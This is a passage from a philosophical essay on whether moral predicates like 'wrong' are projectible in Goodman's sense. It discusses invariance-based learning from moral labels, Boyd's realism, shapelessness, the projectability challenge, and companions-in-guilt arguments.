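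*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a definition of invariance has to specify what stays the same "and across what". Lopez-Paz cites Robert Nozick, who thought that we discover which changes to consider through the same gradual process by which we discover the facts. New facts suggest new tests, whose results revise what we count as a fact. This describes science well, but it means that the invariance view, like Quine's and Goodman's accounts, starts from predicates we already trust. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) calls the problem of predicting under new conditions a modern version of the grue riddle, and concludes that success depends on which hypotheses a learner favours by default.

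The view still improves on a bare appeal to entrenchment or simplicity. We can use it to decide what further evidence to collect, and it requires us to list the differences between environments that we think could matter, so a critic can add one we missed.

### Cultures, periods and wordings

Suppose people in several countries label descriptions of acts as wrong or not wrong, and a network keeps only the features that have the same relation to "wrong" in every country. This would remove some errors. For example, if the only wrongs in one country's examples are assaults, while another's include fraud and cruelty to animals, the network would drop "injures a human being" because its relation to the label varies.

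The features that hold across environments may reflect only what the labellers have in common. "Invariant Risk Minimization", by Arjovsky and colleagues, ends with a dialogue in which a student observes that labels usually come from people, and that the relation between input and label will be stable if they all label in nearly the same way. For moral labels, the stable features would then be the ones that people everywhere use when they call acts wrong. If every society in the sample ignored the suffering of fish, the network would learn to ignore it too, and this pattern would be as stable across environments as the condemnation of murder.

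Disagreement between environments can instead make the method discard a feature it should keep. Suppose half of the labels come from a period when most people accepted slavery and half from a period when most condemned it. "Enslaves someone" then has an unstable relation to "wrong", so the method discards it, even though we now think the earlier labels were mistaken. Lopez-Paz advises against using periods as environments for a model that keeps learning, because the model would reject genuine new patterns that don't match the old data. Moral progress would be one such pattern.

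Using cultures as environments also violates an assumption of the method. The procedure of Peters and colleagues assumes that the environment doesn't act on the target directly, and Lin and colleagues show that their own method can discard true invariant features if the variable that defines the environments is a direct cause of the label. Culture influences which acts people perform, which is harmless here, but it also influences how people judge the same act, which violates the assumption. Even if two cultures share a moral standard, labellers in one may make more random mistakes than those in the other. A sound feature will then agree with the labels less often there, and IRM will count it as unstable.

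A moral realist might say that each culture's labels combine the moral facts with local errors. But to remove the errors, we would need to know which labels were mistaken. A relativist, who thinks that "wrong" means "wrong by our standards", would say that the cultures are labelling different predicates and that we have no reason to expect one stable relation. So if we use cultures as environments, we have already taken a position on whether they are all judging the same thing.

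Even within one culture, a feature may count against an act in one setting and for it in another. Causing pain usually counts against an act, but a physiotherapist may need to cause some pain to find an injury. Holists about reasons think any morally relevant feature can change direction in this way. If a feature does so more often in some environments than in others, it looks unstable, and IRM may discard it even though it matters in every case. Arjovsky and colleagues give a mathematical parallel in which Y is the square of X, and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. The only stable linear rule then ignores X, although X alone determines Y.

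The natural remedy is a richer representation. A network that can compute squares will find the stable relation between X and Y, and one that can combine features might replace "causes pain" with "causes pain without consent". That feature gives the right verdict on the physiotherapist but not on a nurse who vaccinates a frightened toddler, so we would have to add the benefit to the patient, and perhaps further conditions. IRM can succeed only if some combination of features that the network can represent has the same relation to "wrong" in every setting, and a holist may doubt that any does.

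Wordings are safer environments to use than cultures or periods, because rephrasing a description doesn't normally change whether the act was wrong. Lopez-Paz proposes a related procedure for language models. The model lists perspectives or framings that could affect the answer to a question, answers under each one, and extracts what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. He presents this as a sketch, without experiments, and warns that the different contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal that an answer depends on the framing, but it can't reveal an error that runs through all of the training text.

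Choosing the rewordings still takes moral judgment. "The man took the bread" and "the man stole the bread" might describe the same event, and a network that condemns only the second may be reacting to the verb. But someone who thinks a starving man can take bread without stealing it will say the sentences describe different acts and the network should treat them differently.

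## Whether moral properties are natural enough to project

If holists are right that a feature of an act can count for it in one setting and against it in another, the naturalness view has trouble with morality too. The naturalness view holds that "green" is projectible because green things really are alike. Murder, tax fraud and mocking someone's stammer don't look alike, and a sceptic could say that "wrong" groups them as arbitrarily as "grue" groups green stones with blue ones.

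Lewis calls a property natural if sharing it makes things alike, but moral philosophers also use the word in another sense. *Moral naturalists* hold that moral properties are of a kind that the sciences can study, and *nonnaturalists* deny this. A nonnaturalist who thinks that sharing goodness makes things alike would still count goodness as natural in Lewis's sense.

### The definition in physics

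On Lewis's measure, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of basic properties such as charge, and the definition of "wrong" would be very long even on a simple moral theory. Suppose an act is wrong if some alternative would have led to more pleasure. To say this in the terms of physics, we would have to specify which arrangements of particles are creatures, which of their states are pleasures, how to compare amounts of pleasure, and which alternatives the agent had.

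This makes the measure a poor guide to choosing between "wrong" and "grong", the predicate that applies to wrong acts in the training data and to acts outside it that are not wrong. Each can be defined from the other by adding one clause about labelling, so if the clause takes 100 symbols, their definitions can differ in length by only about 100. If "wrong" takes a million symbols, "grong" can be longer by only about one part in ten thousand. In the invented example of green and grue, one definition was more than twice as long as the other. The measure probably also ranks "injures a human being" well above "wrong", since injury is only one of the things a definition of wrongness would have to cover. A learner that followed the measure would then prefer "injures a human being", the rival we want it to reject.

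Some moral realists avoid the problem by counting goodness as perfectly natural, which makes its definition a single symbol. But physicists posit charge because they need it to explain what they observe, and a realist needs a comparable reason to count goodness as perfectly natural, beyond wanting moral predicates to rank above their rivals.

### Boyd's cluster of goods

Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property, but he rejects the demand to define it in the vocabulary of physics because many physical properties have no such definition. Health is one of his examples. A healthy body has a family of properties that tend to maintain each other. Medical research can show that our first opinion about someone's health was wrong, and some comparisons between two people's health have no answer even when we know all the facts.

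His account of moral goodness has the same structure:

1. People have important needs, such as medical care, friendship, control over their own lives, shared work and art. Whatever satisfies these needs is a human good.
2. These goods tend to occur together. They support each other when people enjoy them in balance, and social mechanisms such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education also help to hold them together.
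3. This cluster, with its mechanisms, defines moral goodness. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

If Boyd is right, "good" is projectible for much the same reason as "tiger". Someone who finds most of the goods and mechanisms in an unfamiliar town can expect to find the others too.

Boyd means this as an empirical claim. He compares moral inquiry with science and treats some political changes as unplanned experiments. For instance, nobody could find out how democracy helps to sustain the other goods until the first limited democracies existed. But the evidence could go against him. Slave-owners may have leisure, art and security because other people lack them. Boyd can reply that equality is one of the mechanisms that keep the goods together, so an unequal society will be worse at sustaining them, but some slave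 societies lasted for centuries.

Even if the goods cluster, good acts may not resemble each other. Vaccinating a village and apologising to a friend both foster the cluster of goods but have little else in common, just as sleep and surgery both promote health. To recognise good acts, a learner would need to know enough about people to work out how an act affects them. The account also defines only goodness, so it needs a further theory of which failures to promote the good are wrong.

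Boyd offers this as a worked example to show that moral realism is defensible, and leaves supporters of other moral theories to develop their own versions. He accepts that adjusting our beliefs to fit each other leads towards the truth only if the beliefs we start from are approximately true in the relevant respects. The same condition applies to a language model, because it starts from what people have written.

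### What "wrong" refers to

Moral words must also refer to the cluster. For Boyd, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Two cultures can therefore define "good" differently and still use it to refer to the same property.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged theories of this kind with a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*. On a planet much like ours, people use "wrong" to guide their conduct as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the word. The property might be having bad consequences on Earth and breaching a duty on Twin Earth. If a word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, an Earthling who calls a lie right and a Twin Earthling who calls the same lie wrong may both be speaking truly. But most people think that the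 two disagree, so at least one must be mistaken.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, responded by extending Lewis's answer to the puzzle about plus and quus. On their view, if one of the properties that roughly fit both planets' use of "wrong" is much more natural than the rest, both planets' words refer to it, and people whose usage departs from it are mistaken. Philosophers call such a property a *reference magnet*. If "wrong" has one, the word already names a property we have reason to think is projectible.

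This requires a suitable natural property to exist. Every plausible candidate has a very long definition, which makes it unnatural on Lewis's measure, and the most natural property nearby may be crude. If "causes pain" were close enough to our usage, "wrong" would refer to it, and dentists would act wrongly whenever they caused pain. A defender can rank properties by their naturalness for a particular subject, as biologists might count a species as natural whatever its definition in physics. But if moral theory supplies the ranking for morality, the ranking is not independent evidence that "wrong" is projectible.

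Other explanations of the shared reference don't depend on a magnet of this kind. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, starts from radical interpretation, roughly the idea that people's words and thoughts have whatever content makes best sense of them, and adds assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the Moral Twin Earth objection, because it requires that the way people use a word give them knowledge of the property it refers to, so causal influence alone is not enough. Moral realism may not need a shared reference at all. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends Boyd against Sharon Street, who objects that other communities' evaluative words could have picked out other properties. It replies that our attitudes settle only which property a word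 picks out, so each community could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A network that learned "wrong" from one community's labels might then be right about the property that community has in mind but misleading about another community's.

### The shapelessness thesis

John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy are the philosophers most closely associated with the *shapelessness thesis*, the view that wrong acts share no pattern that we could state in non-moral terms. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) presents McDowell's argument. We could list any number of acts that a moral word applies to, describing each in non-moral terms, and those terms might still give us no way to group exactly these acts together. In that case, nobody could learn to apply the word to new acts by studying the list. Tsu gives the example of a Chinese man who puts on colourful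 clothes and dances for his aged parents as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, see what they have in common, and still not understand why they count as filial piety.

Dancy says his position is stronger than the claim that moral properties are shapeless in non-moral terms. Even if moral properties turned out to be natural, he would deny that any pattern in the other natural properties connects them. His wider view is *moral particularism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version holds that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable set of principles, which are at best crutches. Many particularists go further and hold that no true principles link non-moral features to moral verdicts. These particularists need shapelessness, because a non-moral feature shared by all and only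 wrong acts would supply a principle.

The thesis also matters for "thick" words such as "cruel", which both describe an act and evaluate it. Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks we cannot separate the description from the evaluation must also accept that the evaluative is shapeless in non-evaluative terms.

But shapelessness may not be peculiar to morality. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* explains the evidence for it by general factors that aren't specific to evaluation. Outside ethics, for example, coins, cowrie shells and bank records share no pattern that a physicist could state, yet economists successfully make predictions about money. A predicate can therefore be shapeless in one vocabulary and still be projectible for people who have a better one.

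### The patterns argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that wrong acts must share some non-moral pattern. They point out that descriptive information changes our verdicts. We may think an act is wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when we hear that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result.

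Their argument, as Tsu reports it, starts from the fact that we learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet apply it correctly to new acts. The best explanation is that we have noticed something the old and new cases share. This may be a complicated disjunction of features, as with games, which have no single feature in common. If there were no pattern at all, our agreement about which new acts are wrong would be incredible.

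This argument needs more than *supervenience*, the principle that acts alike in every non-moral respect are also alike morally. Supervenience guarantees only that some function takes non-moral descriptions to verdicts. In Abu-Mostafa's example of strings with three yes/no attributes, all 256 rules are such functions, including the patternless ones. Success on new cases is much better evidence that moral verdicts follow a pattern. Suppose that 20 yes/no facts settle whether an act is wrong, which gives about a million kinds of act, and that a separate coin toss sets the verdict for each kind. Someone who has learned the verdicts for 1,000 kinds would have a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of getting at least 90 of 100 new kinds right.

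Tsu collects several replies to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Psychologists have found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that we learn a concept from its typical members instead of looking for something they all share. Other researchers think we learn defaults with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. Both replies count against the idea that wrong acts must all share one feature, but neither shows that there is no pattern. "Sufficiently like these typical cases" and "wrong unless one of these exceptions applies" are also patterns, and a programmer could code either as a rule.

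Another reply is that a pattern we can learn would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has stated one. This assumes that we can state whatever we learn. We recognise friends' faces by patterns we can't put into words, and we might recognise wrongness the same way.

McDowell's reply is the hardest to answer. He suggests that people who use a moral word agree about new cases because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters. He allows that the acts might have a pattern but denies that our agreement requires one. But features of the acts must trigger these shared reactions, so someone who knew enough psychology could describe the acts that trigger them. The description would be mostly about people, much as an account of disgusting foods would mention human noses more than chemistry. The acts would then have a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's sense, but a learner without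 our reactions would have little reason to group them that way.

Tsu adds that we can use a word consistently for things that are unlike each other. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If "wrong" is like "jade", projecting it from some cases to others is risky, just as a jeweller who had measured only the density of jadeite would be mistaken to expect the same density in nephrite.

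Even so, "wrong" would differ from "grue" in that labelling an act doesn't change whether it is wrong. By Thorn and Schurz's argument, a large random sample of correctly labelled acts would therefore give a good estimate of what share of all acts are wrong, however little wrong acts have in common.

### The projectability challenge

Jackson, Pettit and Smith take our success with new cases as evidence for a pattern in non-moral terms. Bengson, Cuneo and Reisner (2020), in *The Projectability Challenge to Moral Naturalism*, use the same success to put pressure on naturalists. They ask how ordinary people can apply moral concepts accurately, and with justification, in unfamiliar situations. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Cuneo and Reisner describe two such situations:

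- In Forgiveness, an old enemy who caused your family great hardship sincerely asks to be forgiven. Nothing in your moral outlook covers the case. After reflection, you decide that people are not generally required to forgive, but that it is right to do so here.
- In Spying, your cousin admits that he has been spying on a neighbour but will do nothing with what he learns. You have always thought that only harmful acts are wrong. Hearing his confession, you conclude that this is wrong although it harms nobody.

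They note that their use of "projection" is related to Goodman's but distinct. Goodman asked which predicates we should extend, whereas they take the concept "wrong" as given and ask how someone extends it correctly. The spying case is still close to Goodman's problem, because "wrong" and "causes harm" could both have fitted every act you had judged before.

The solution they offer nonnaturalists has three parts. Experiencing wrong acts, or reflecting on them, improves our grasp of the concept of wrongness. A better grasp enables us to judge new cases. The conditions under which the concept applies also match the conditions under which an act has the property of being wrong. For example, it is part of the nature of the concept that it applies to killing others for sport, and part of the nature of the property that such killing has it. When you reflect on your cousin's spying, you learn that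 the concept covers spying for prurient reasons, and because of the match you also learn that such spying is wrong.

They think naturalists will struggle to say the same. Some naturalists identify wrongness with an infinite list of natural properties joined by "or". But seeing one wrong act doesn't reveal the rest of the list, any more than drinking water reveals its chemical formula. We see very different mixtures of light as a single colour, such as mauve, because our eyes have only three types of cone cell, but Cuneo and Reisner know of no similar mechanism for wrongness. Other naturalists identify wrongness with something simpler, and risk misclassifying some acts. "Causes pain", for instance, leaves out painless wrongs and wrongly includes justified pain. Naturalists who don't reduce wrongness to anything else can get the cases right, but must explain why it counts as natural.

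The comparison with eyes seems to overlook that learning can also produce a mechanism that gives one response to many unlike inputs. A trained network is one such mechanism, and a brain that learned from moral examples may be another. Cuneo and Reisner consider a related view, on which a concept is a set of rules, and concede that it would let naturalists explain projection easily. They reject it because it requires people to carry too much information in their heads. *Naturalism and the Projectability Challenge* (2023) goes further and argues that every variety of naturalism can explain our success in projecting moral predicates.

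Their own explanation covers how people extend whichever concept they have, but it doesn't address Goodman's question of why that concept should be "wrong" rather than "grong". Someone who had the concept "grong" could also improve their grasp of it, and its conditions of application would match the conditions for being grong.

### What success on new cases would show

Suppose a network is trained on labelled descriptions of acts, and careful people agree with nearly all of its judgments about kinds of act that were not in its training data. The network may seem to have found the pattern that McDowell thought need not exist.

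Whether a network that identifies wrong acts has found a non-moral pattern in them depends on how the acts are described. When people describe what others do, they use words that already contain a verdict, such as "stole" and "bullied". Suppose such words appear in 90 per cent of the descriptions of wrong acts and 5 per cent of the others, and that half of the acts are wrong. A network that looks only for these words will be right 92.5 per cent of the time. This score is compatible with shapelessness, which is only the view that non-moral terms fail to capture wrongness.

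Removing the verdicts is difficult. Cuneo and Reisner offer a list of wrong acts "specified in purely natural terms", which includes cheating on one's tax forms and abusing one's position of power, but "cheating" and "abusing" are condemnations. Even "owner" and "promise" may depend on rules about what people owe each other. A strict description would include only what people did, believed and wanted, and what happened as a result.

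If a network given such descriptions succeeded on new kinds of act, its architecture and weights would form a rule that leads from non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts. The strong thesis that no such rule exists would then be false, at least for the verdicts of the people who marked the test. But the rule could be far too long for anyone to use. A network with a billion weights, printed at ten characters each, would fill 10,000 books of a million characters. Cuneo and Reisner's version of shapelessness could still be true, since they deny only that people with our limits can find and use a sufficiently general pattern in non-moral terms.

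McDowell's followers could also ask how the network learned the rule. Language models learn in pretraining from text full of praise and blame. Such a model might turn a neutral description back into "he betrayed her" and judge that instead. It would have learned from us the outlook that, on McDowell's view, we need in order to see what wrong acts have in common. A better test would use a network trained on no evaluative words except the labels, but people rarely write about each other without evaluation.

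A network's failure to extend a moral predicate to new kinds of act would be weaker evidence than a success, because a bias toward simple functions can keep it from finding a complex one, and the training data may be too limited. Success on familiar kinds of act would also be weak evidence, since a patchwork of separate rules can achieve it. The test therefore has to leave whole kinds of act out of the training data. For example, a network could learn from cases of violence and theft and then judge breaches of confidence.

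## The argument that moral concepts are no worse off than green

Suppose a network learns "wrong" from cases of violence and theft, then judges breaches of confidence as careful people do. A critic can accept this result and still deny that the network has learned anything objective. Many predicates fit the training cases, and the network projects this one because of its training history. With another history, it might have projected a different predicate that fit those cases equally well.

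One reply is that the same goes for "green". If Goodman is right, we project "green" rather than "grue" because of what people have projected before, yet nobody concludes that the colour of emeralds is a matter of opinion. Philosophers call this a *companions in guilt* argument, which defends morality by showing that an objection to it would apply equally to something we are right to keep.

### Companions in guilt

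In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie defended the *moral error theory*, the view that people who make moral judgements are trying to state moral facts but there are no such facts. He thought his opponents' best move was to "look for companions in guilt", which is the source of the phrase.

The philosophers Christopher Cowie and Richard Rowland give a simple example in the introduction to a collection of essays on the strategy. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the Earth. Scientists put it at about 4.5 billion years and young-earth creationists at about 6,000, and neither side looks likely to give way. There is still a fact about the Earth's age, so widespread disagreement about a subject doesn't show that there are no facts about it.

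Cowie and Rowland find two claims in such arguments. The *companionship claim* is that the objection applies to both subjects. The *costliness claim* is that giving up the companion would be so implausible that we should give up the objection instead. Here the companionship claim is the weaker of the two, since geologists can explain the creationists' mistakes, and it isn't clear that either side of a moral dispute can explain where the other goes wrong.

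An early version of this argument compared moral properties with colours. John McDowell argued in the 1980s that colours depend on how things affect creatures with our senses, but that a rose isn't blue just because someone thinks it is. Moral properties might likewise depend on human sensibilities and still leave room for mistakes. Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright objected that the comparison is poor, because calling an act wrong evaluates it, while calling a stone green doesn't. Recent work has mostly compared morality with other subjects that are about what people should do or think, especially reasons for belief.

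Whether two concepts are companions depends on the objection, though. The critic of the network worries that history settles how the network extends "wrong", not that the word is evaluative. "Green" may be a good companion for "wrong" when the worry is about history.

### The version built on Goodman

The argument runs as follows:

1. The critic says that a learned moral concept is not objective because its projectibility depends on its training history.
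2. On Goodman's theory, the projectibility of every predicate depends on history, namely the record of past projections.
3. Scientific predicates such as "conducts electricity" are objective all the same.
4. So dependence on history does not stop a predicate from being objective, and the critic's reason fails.

This argument is a reconstruction. The second premise comes from Goodman and the form from Mackie's opponents, but they were not writing about concepts that a network has learned. The most similar published claim is probably in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, where the American philosopher Hilary Putnam says that he can recognise that a particular culture shaped him and still claim objective validity for his judgements.

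Goodman stated the second premise most bluntly in *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), an essay for the magazine *Partisan Review*. He points out that a category is a way of sorting things, so it can't be true or false. But it can be right or wrong, and an induction that uses a wrong category is invalid even if its conclusion is true. A category becomes right by becoming entrenched, through what he calls "inertia modified by invention". In his view, rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment", so categories don't become entrenched because they were already right.

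Goodman then extends the point to truth. On his view, a hypothesis is true if it becomes acceptable and stays acceptable. Acceptability involves valid induction, which involves right categories, which involve entrenchment. He concludes that "habit must be recognized as an integral ingredient of truth", though he says he is not defining truth.

For Goodman, truth is only one kind of rightness. An abstract painting makes no statement, but it may show a way of seeing that we test by looking at other things, much as we test a hypothesis on new cases. Someone defending the network can use this idea, because a learned concept is also a way of sorting, not a statement. A person who doubts that moral judgements can be true might still accept that some ways of sorting acts are right and others wrong. The defender can also use Goodman's view that we justify rules and inductions by adjusting each to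 the other. Rawls applied the same method to ethics, so on this view we judge science and ethics by the same kind of standard.

The claim that moral concepts are no worse off than green has a weak point here. For Goodman, predicates became entrenched through public argument over hypotheses, and a network's training involves no such argument. A defender can reply that people supply this argument when they compare a network's verdicts with their own principles and correct whichever they trust less. That seems right, but it means that the concept gets its standing from those corrections rather than from the training that gave the network the concept.

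### Whether failed predictions make the difference

A critic can ask why we are so sure of the third premise, that scientific predicates are objective. One answer is that predictions made with them can turn out false. After t, we can check newly mined emeralds to see whether projecting "green" or "grue" was the mistake, whereas the only check on a network's use of "wrong" is whether people agree with it.

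Putnam has two replies to contrasts of this sort. The first is that we can rarely test a scientific statement alone. Newton's theory of gravity implies no observations until we add further assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or one of those assumptions is false, and what we test together may include values as well as facts. His second reply concerns the Aztecs, who sacrificed people because they believed supernatural beings would otherwise be angry. Since the practice depended on this false belief, he sees no reason to call the belief false but refuse to call the practice wrong.

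The Aztec case shows that a failed prediction can undermine a moral judgement, but it does so by undermining a factual belief behind the judgement. A slave owner who knows exactly how much the people he enslaves suffer, and doesn't care, need not have made any false predictions. Boyd could disagree, since on his theory an unequal society should be worse at sustaining the cluster of human goods. So whether moral predicates can fail visibly depends on which moral theory is correct, and the argument from Goodman can't settle that.

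A defender could compare moral concepts to arithmetic instead of green, since nobody learns that 7 + 5 = 12 by waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. Cowie and Rowland report the usual answer, which is that the best scientific explanations seem to need mathematics, so their success indirectly supports it, but they don't seem to need moral facts.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason for thinking that values are worse off than colours. According to Putnam, Williams held that neither "green" nor "chaste" would appear in a description of the world that was independent of every perspective. But colour words serve interests that all human beings share, while "chaste" serves the interests of one community, which may conflict with those of another. People who learn that green depends on their eyes go on using the word as before, but those who learn that "chaste" depends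 on their community's outlook may no longer be able to use it with conviction.

Putnam replies that no description is independent of every perspective, in physics or anywhere else. We can treat a stone as a collection of brief stages of particles, or as a single thing that might have been made of different particles, and he thinks this choice is up to us rather than settled by the stone itself. He also sees no evidence that science is converging on one final theory. He concludes that any view of the world we can have reflects our interests, but that we can still hold that some views and interests are better than others.

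This is a fair answer to the claim that only science escapes human perspective. It doesn't answer Williams's other point, because more people would still share the interests behind "green" than those behind "chaste". That difference matters for a network whose moral labels came from one community. A defender of the comparison would do better to base it on concepts such as cruelty, if people nearly everywhere turn out to need them.

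### Giving up Goodman, or giving up on science

A critic can also reject the second premise. Dorst remarks that Goodman's own solution to the riddle has had surprisingly little attention, and someone who prefers Lewis's account has no reason to accept that solution. On Lewis's account, history explains how we came to have the word "green", but projecting it works because green things really are alike.

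The defender doesn't need all of Goodman's theory, however. It is enough that every learner that goes beyond its evidence relies on something besides the evidence, such as an inherited standard of similarity or the coding of its inputs. If all learning depends on such things, a moral concept's dependence on them is not in itself an objection to it.

But the critic can still ask whether the learner's history would have produced the same concept whatever the facts had been. People whose colour words ignored how things looked would have picked a lot of unripe fruit, so the facts helped to shape those words. Training, however, penalises a network for departing from its labels, so it keeps a moral concept in line with the moral facts only if the labellers' judgements already were. Comparing "wrong" with "green" does not answer this objection. Philosophers call such objections *debunking arguments*,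 and usually aim them at human moral beliefs that evolution may have shaped. In the collection he edited with Rowland, Cowie argues that if we understand these arguments as being about what explains our beliefs, they are exactly as strong against mathematics as against morality. If he is right, moral concepts may still be no worse off than mathematical ones in this respect, even though they are worse off than "green".

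Someone could also accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Cowie and Rowland list this among the strategy's weaknesses. A person who accepts that "if moral concepts fail, scientific ones fail too" can keep both or drop both, depending on which they were more confident about at the start.

Goodman's own writings give some encouragement to people who would drop both. In his 1984 essay he holds that true statements can conflict, as "the Earth is at rest" and "the Earth goes round the sun" do. Lilla (1984), discussing Goodman's book *Ways of Worldmaking* in the same issue, reports the charge that his theory lets anyone create a private world and crawl into it. Goodman thought the meaning of truth lies in us and our descriptions, not in the worlds we describe. If "objective" means "correct whatever anyone thinks", someone who accepts the second premise for Goodman's reasons will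 probably doubt the third.

History may decide which hypotheses we are justified in adopting without deciding what colour emeralds are. Goodman would have resisted putting it that way, but it lets a person hold both premises. The conclusion is then only that a concept selected by training history may or may not correspond to something objective.

The natural objection to dropping both is that we are far surer that copper conducts electricity than we are of any theory of objectivity. If someone asks why, we will probably mention all the wires that have worked. But that record of success is exactly the advantage that the critic says morality lacks. The more we say to show how much we would lose by giving up science, the less science looks like a companion to morality.

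### Cowie's argument and Campbell's defence

Cowie (2014) argues in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* that companions in guilt arguments in general suffer from this sort of tension. He criticizes the comparison between moral reasons and reasons for belief. Error theorists usually say that morality requires *categorical* reasons, which apply to people regardless of their desires or their society's conventions, and that no such reasons exist. Their opponents answer that evidence gives us categorical reasons for belief. If the departure board shows a train leaving at 8.25, you have a reason to believe that it leaves then, whether or not you want it to.

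Cowie replied that we are confident about reasons for belief because they have a special property. For instance, it may be self-defeating to deny that they exist, because then there would be no reason to accept the denial. Moral reasons lack this property, he argued, so our confidence in reasons for belief does not extend to them. His critics pointed out that he had conceded too much, because if reasons for belief exist and are categorical, then categorical reasons exist, and the error theorist's argument is unsound.

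The same reply is available in the argument from Goodman, and I think it works up to a point. Suppose that "conducts electricity" is objective only because it has survived so many tests. It still depends on history, so the principle that nothing dependent on history is objective must be false. But the critic can adopt the narrower principle that a predicate is not objective if it both depends on history and has never faced a test it could fail. "Conducts electricity" is not a counterexample to this principle, because it has faced such tests.

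Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, repairs his argument with a dilemma. Either reasons for belief are just relations of evidential support, or they are something more. Evidence supports a belief, roughly, when it makes the belief more probable.

If they are something more, an error theorist who already denies that torture is wrong can readily deny that anyone has a categorical reason to believe in the 8.25. She can accept that there is evidence for it, and say that the evidence gives you a reason to believe only if you have some reason to care about the truth. Cowie thinks this fits our reaction to trivia. If you have evidence about something that is of no interest or use to you, it is hard to see why you ought to form a belief about it on that basis.

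If reasons for belief are instead nothing more than evidential support, they reduce to facts about probability, which physics needs anyway. The comparison with moral reasons then fails, because the error theorist objected to moral reasons on the grounds that they seem not to reduce to anything of the kind. Cowie considers the reply that moral reasons might be reducible too, and suggests several differences. An action needs a desire to motivate it, and a belief doesn't. Belief may also aim at truth in a way that has no equivalent in action.

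Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, attacks both halves. G. E. Moore's paradox is that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both parts could easily be true. Campbell thinks it is at least as absurd to say "I have evidence for this but no reason to believe it". In one example, Abe finds a tiger's paw print in a forest and accepts it as evidence that a tiger is near, but says she has no reason to think so because she doesn't care. Campbell doubts that anyone could be in this state of mind.

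He thinks nobody has to investigate trivia. But once you have evidence for a trivial claim, you have a reason to believe it, just as nobody has to make a promise but whoever makes one must keep it. Otherwise a child bored by arithmetic would have no reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

An error theorist might answer that responding to evidence is only a rule of the game of believing, and that we could play another game. Campbell replies that the comparison fails when new cases turn up. Two players who disagree about whether a ball is out can settle it by decree, or each can play by house rules. Now suppose explorers find large cats near another star that are genetically like tigers but eat plants. Abe had always said that all tigers eat meat. Nothing in her head when she said it determined whether these animals count as tigers, but she can't decree an answer, because her answer will affect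 her other beliefs about animals, and other speakers can hold her to shared standards.

This part of Campbell's defence bears most closely on Goodman. Past use didn't fix how to extend "tiger", just as it doesn't fix how to extend "green" or "wrong", but there were still better and worse ways to extend it. In all three cases, the rest of our beliefs and other people's criticism constrain how we extend the word.

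Campbell answers the other half of the dilemma by saying that a reason is always a reason for somebody. A probability relation between two facts doesn't involve anybody, so reducing reasons for belief to such relations would leave out what made them reasons. If Cowie claims only that reasons for belief rest on facts about probability, they don't differ from moral reasons in this respect, because most moral realists agree that moral reasons also rest on ordinary facts.

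Campbell acknowledges that his defence depends on rejecting the idea that the content of a judgement, and so what would make it true, is fixed independently of the people who make it. He regards that idea as an inflated standard of objectivity, and thinks companions in guilt arguments are valuable because they bring the standard "back to earth". An error theorist who holds moral facts to the inflated standard can agree that they don't meet it and take this to support error theory. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) makes the related point that objections to giving up categorical reasons will do little to persuade people who never believed in them. So the strategy is most likely to persuade those who already think that evidence binds everyone.

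Cowie limits his 2015 conclusion to the comparison with reasons for belief, so it doesn't refute the argument from Goodman. The earlier tension threatens that argument more, because it arises for any companion that we trust for reasons that don't apply to morality.

### Bad concepts with long histories

Even if all four steps of the argument are sound, they only remove the objection that a concept's dependence on history stops it from being objective. The same steps would remove that objection to "born under Scorpio", which astrologers have projected for many centuries and which is a poor predicate for other reasons. They would also remove it for "wrong" and for any rival that a network might have learned in its place. A defender can reasonably say that the argument was only meant to remove the objection, and that evidence in favour of a moral concept has to come from elsewhere, such as success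 on kinds of act that were absent from the network's training data.

Goodman's claim that the entrenched categories are the right ones has a more troubling consequence if taken literally. For centuries many legal systems punished a wife's adultery and overlooked or excused a husband's. Judges and clergy projected "unfaithful wife" in case after case, while the idea that infidelity is equally serious in a husband or a wife has a much shorter record. If past use alone determines which categories are right, the old classification is right, and so are classifications by caste or race.

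Goodman has a partial answer to this. People invent new categories as well as keep old ones, and a new predicate can inherit standing from a more general one that people have long used. "Treat like cases alike" is an old principle, and reformers can appeal to it to replace "unfaithful wife" with "unfaithful spouse". Goodman also allowed people to drop an accepted rule when it conflicted with a verdict they were less willing to give up.

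The principle "Treat like cases alike" doesn't determine which cases are alike. Someone who thinks a wife's infidelity is a different kind of act from a husband's, because it casts doubt on who fathered the heir, can apply the principle sincerely. Adjusting his rules and verdicts to each other will then make his views more consistent without making them fairer. In his discussion of *Ways of Worldmaking*, Lilla asked how much we should want to transform the scientific and moral practices we inherit. Entrenchment can't settle that question, because it reflects only how much people have transformed those practices so far.

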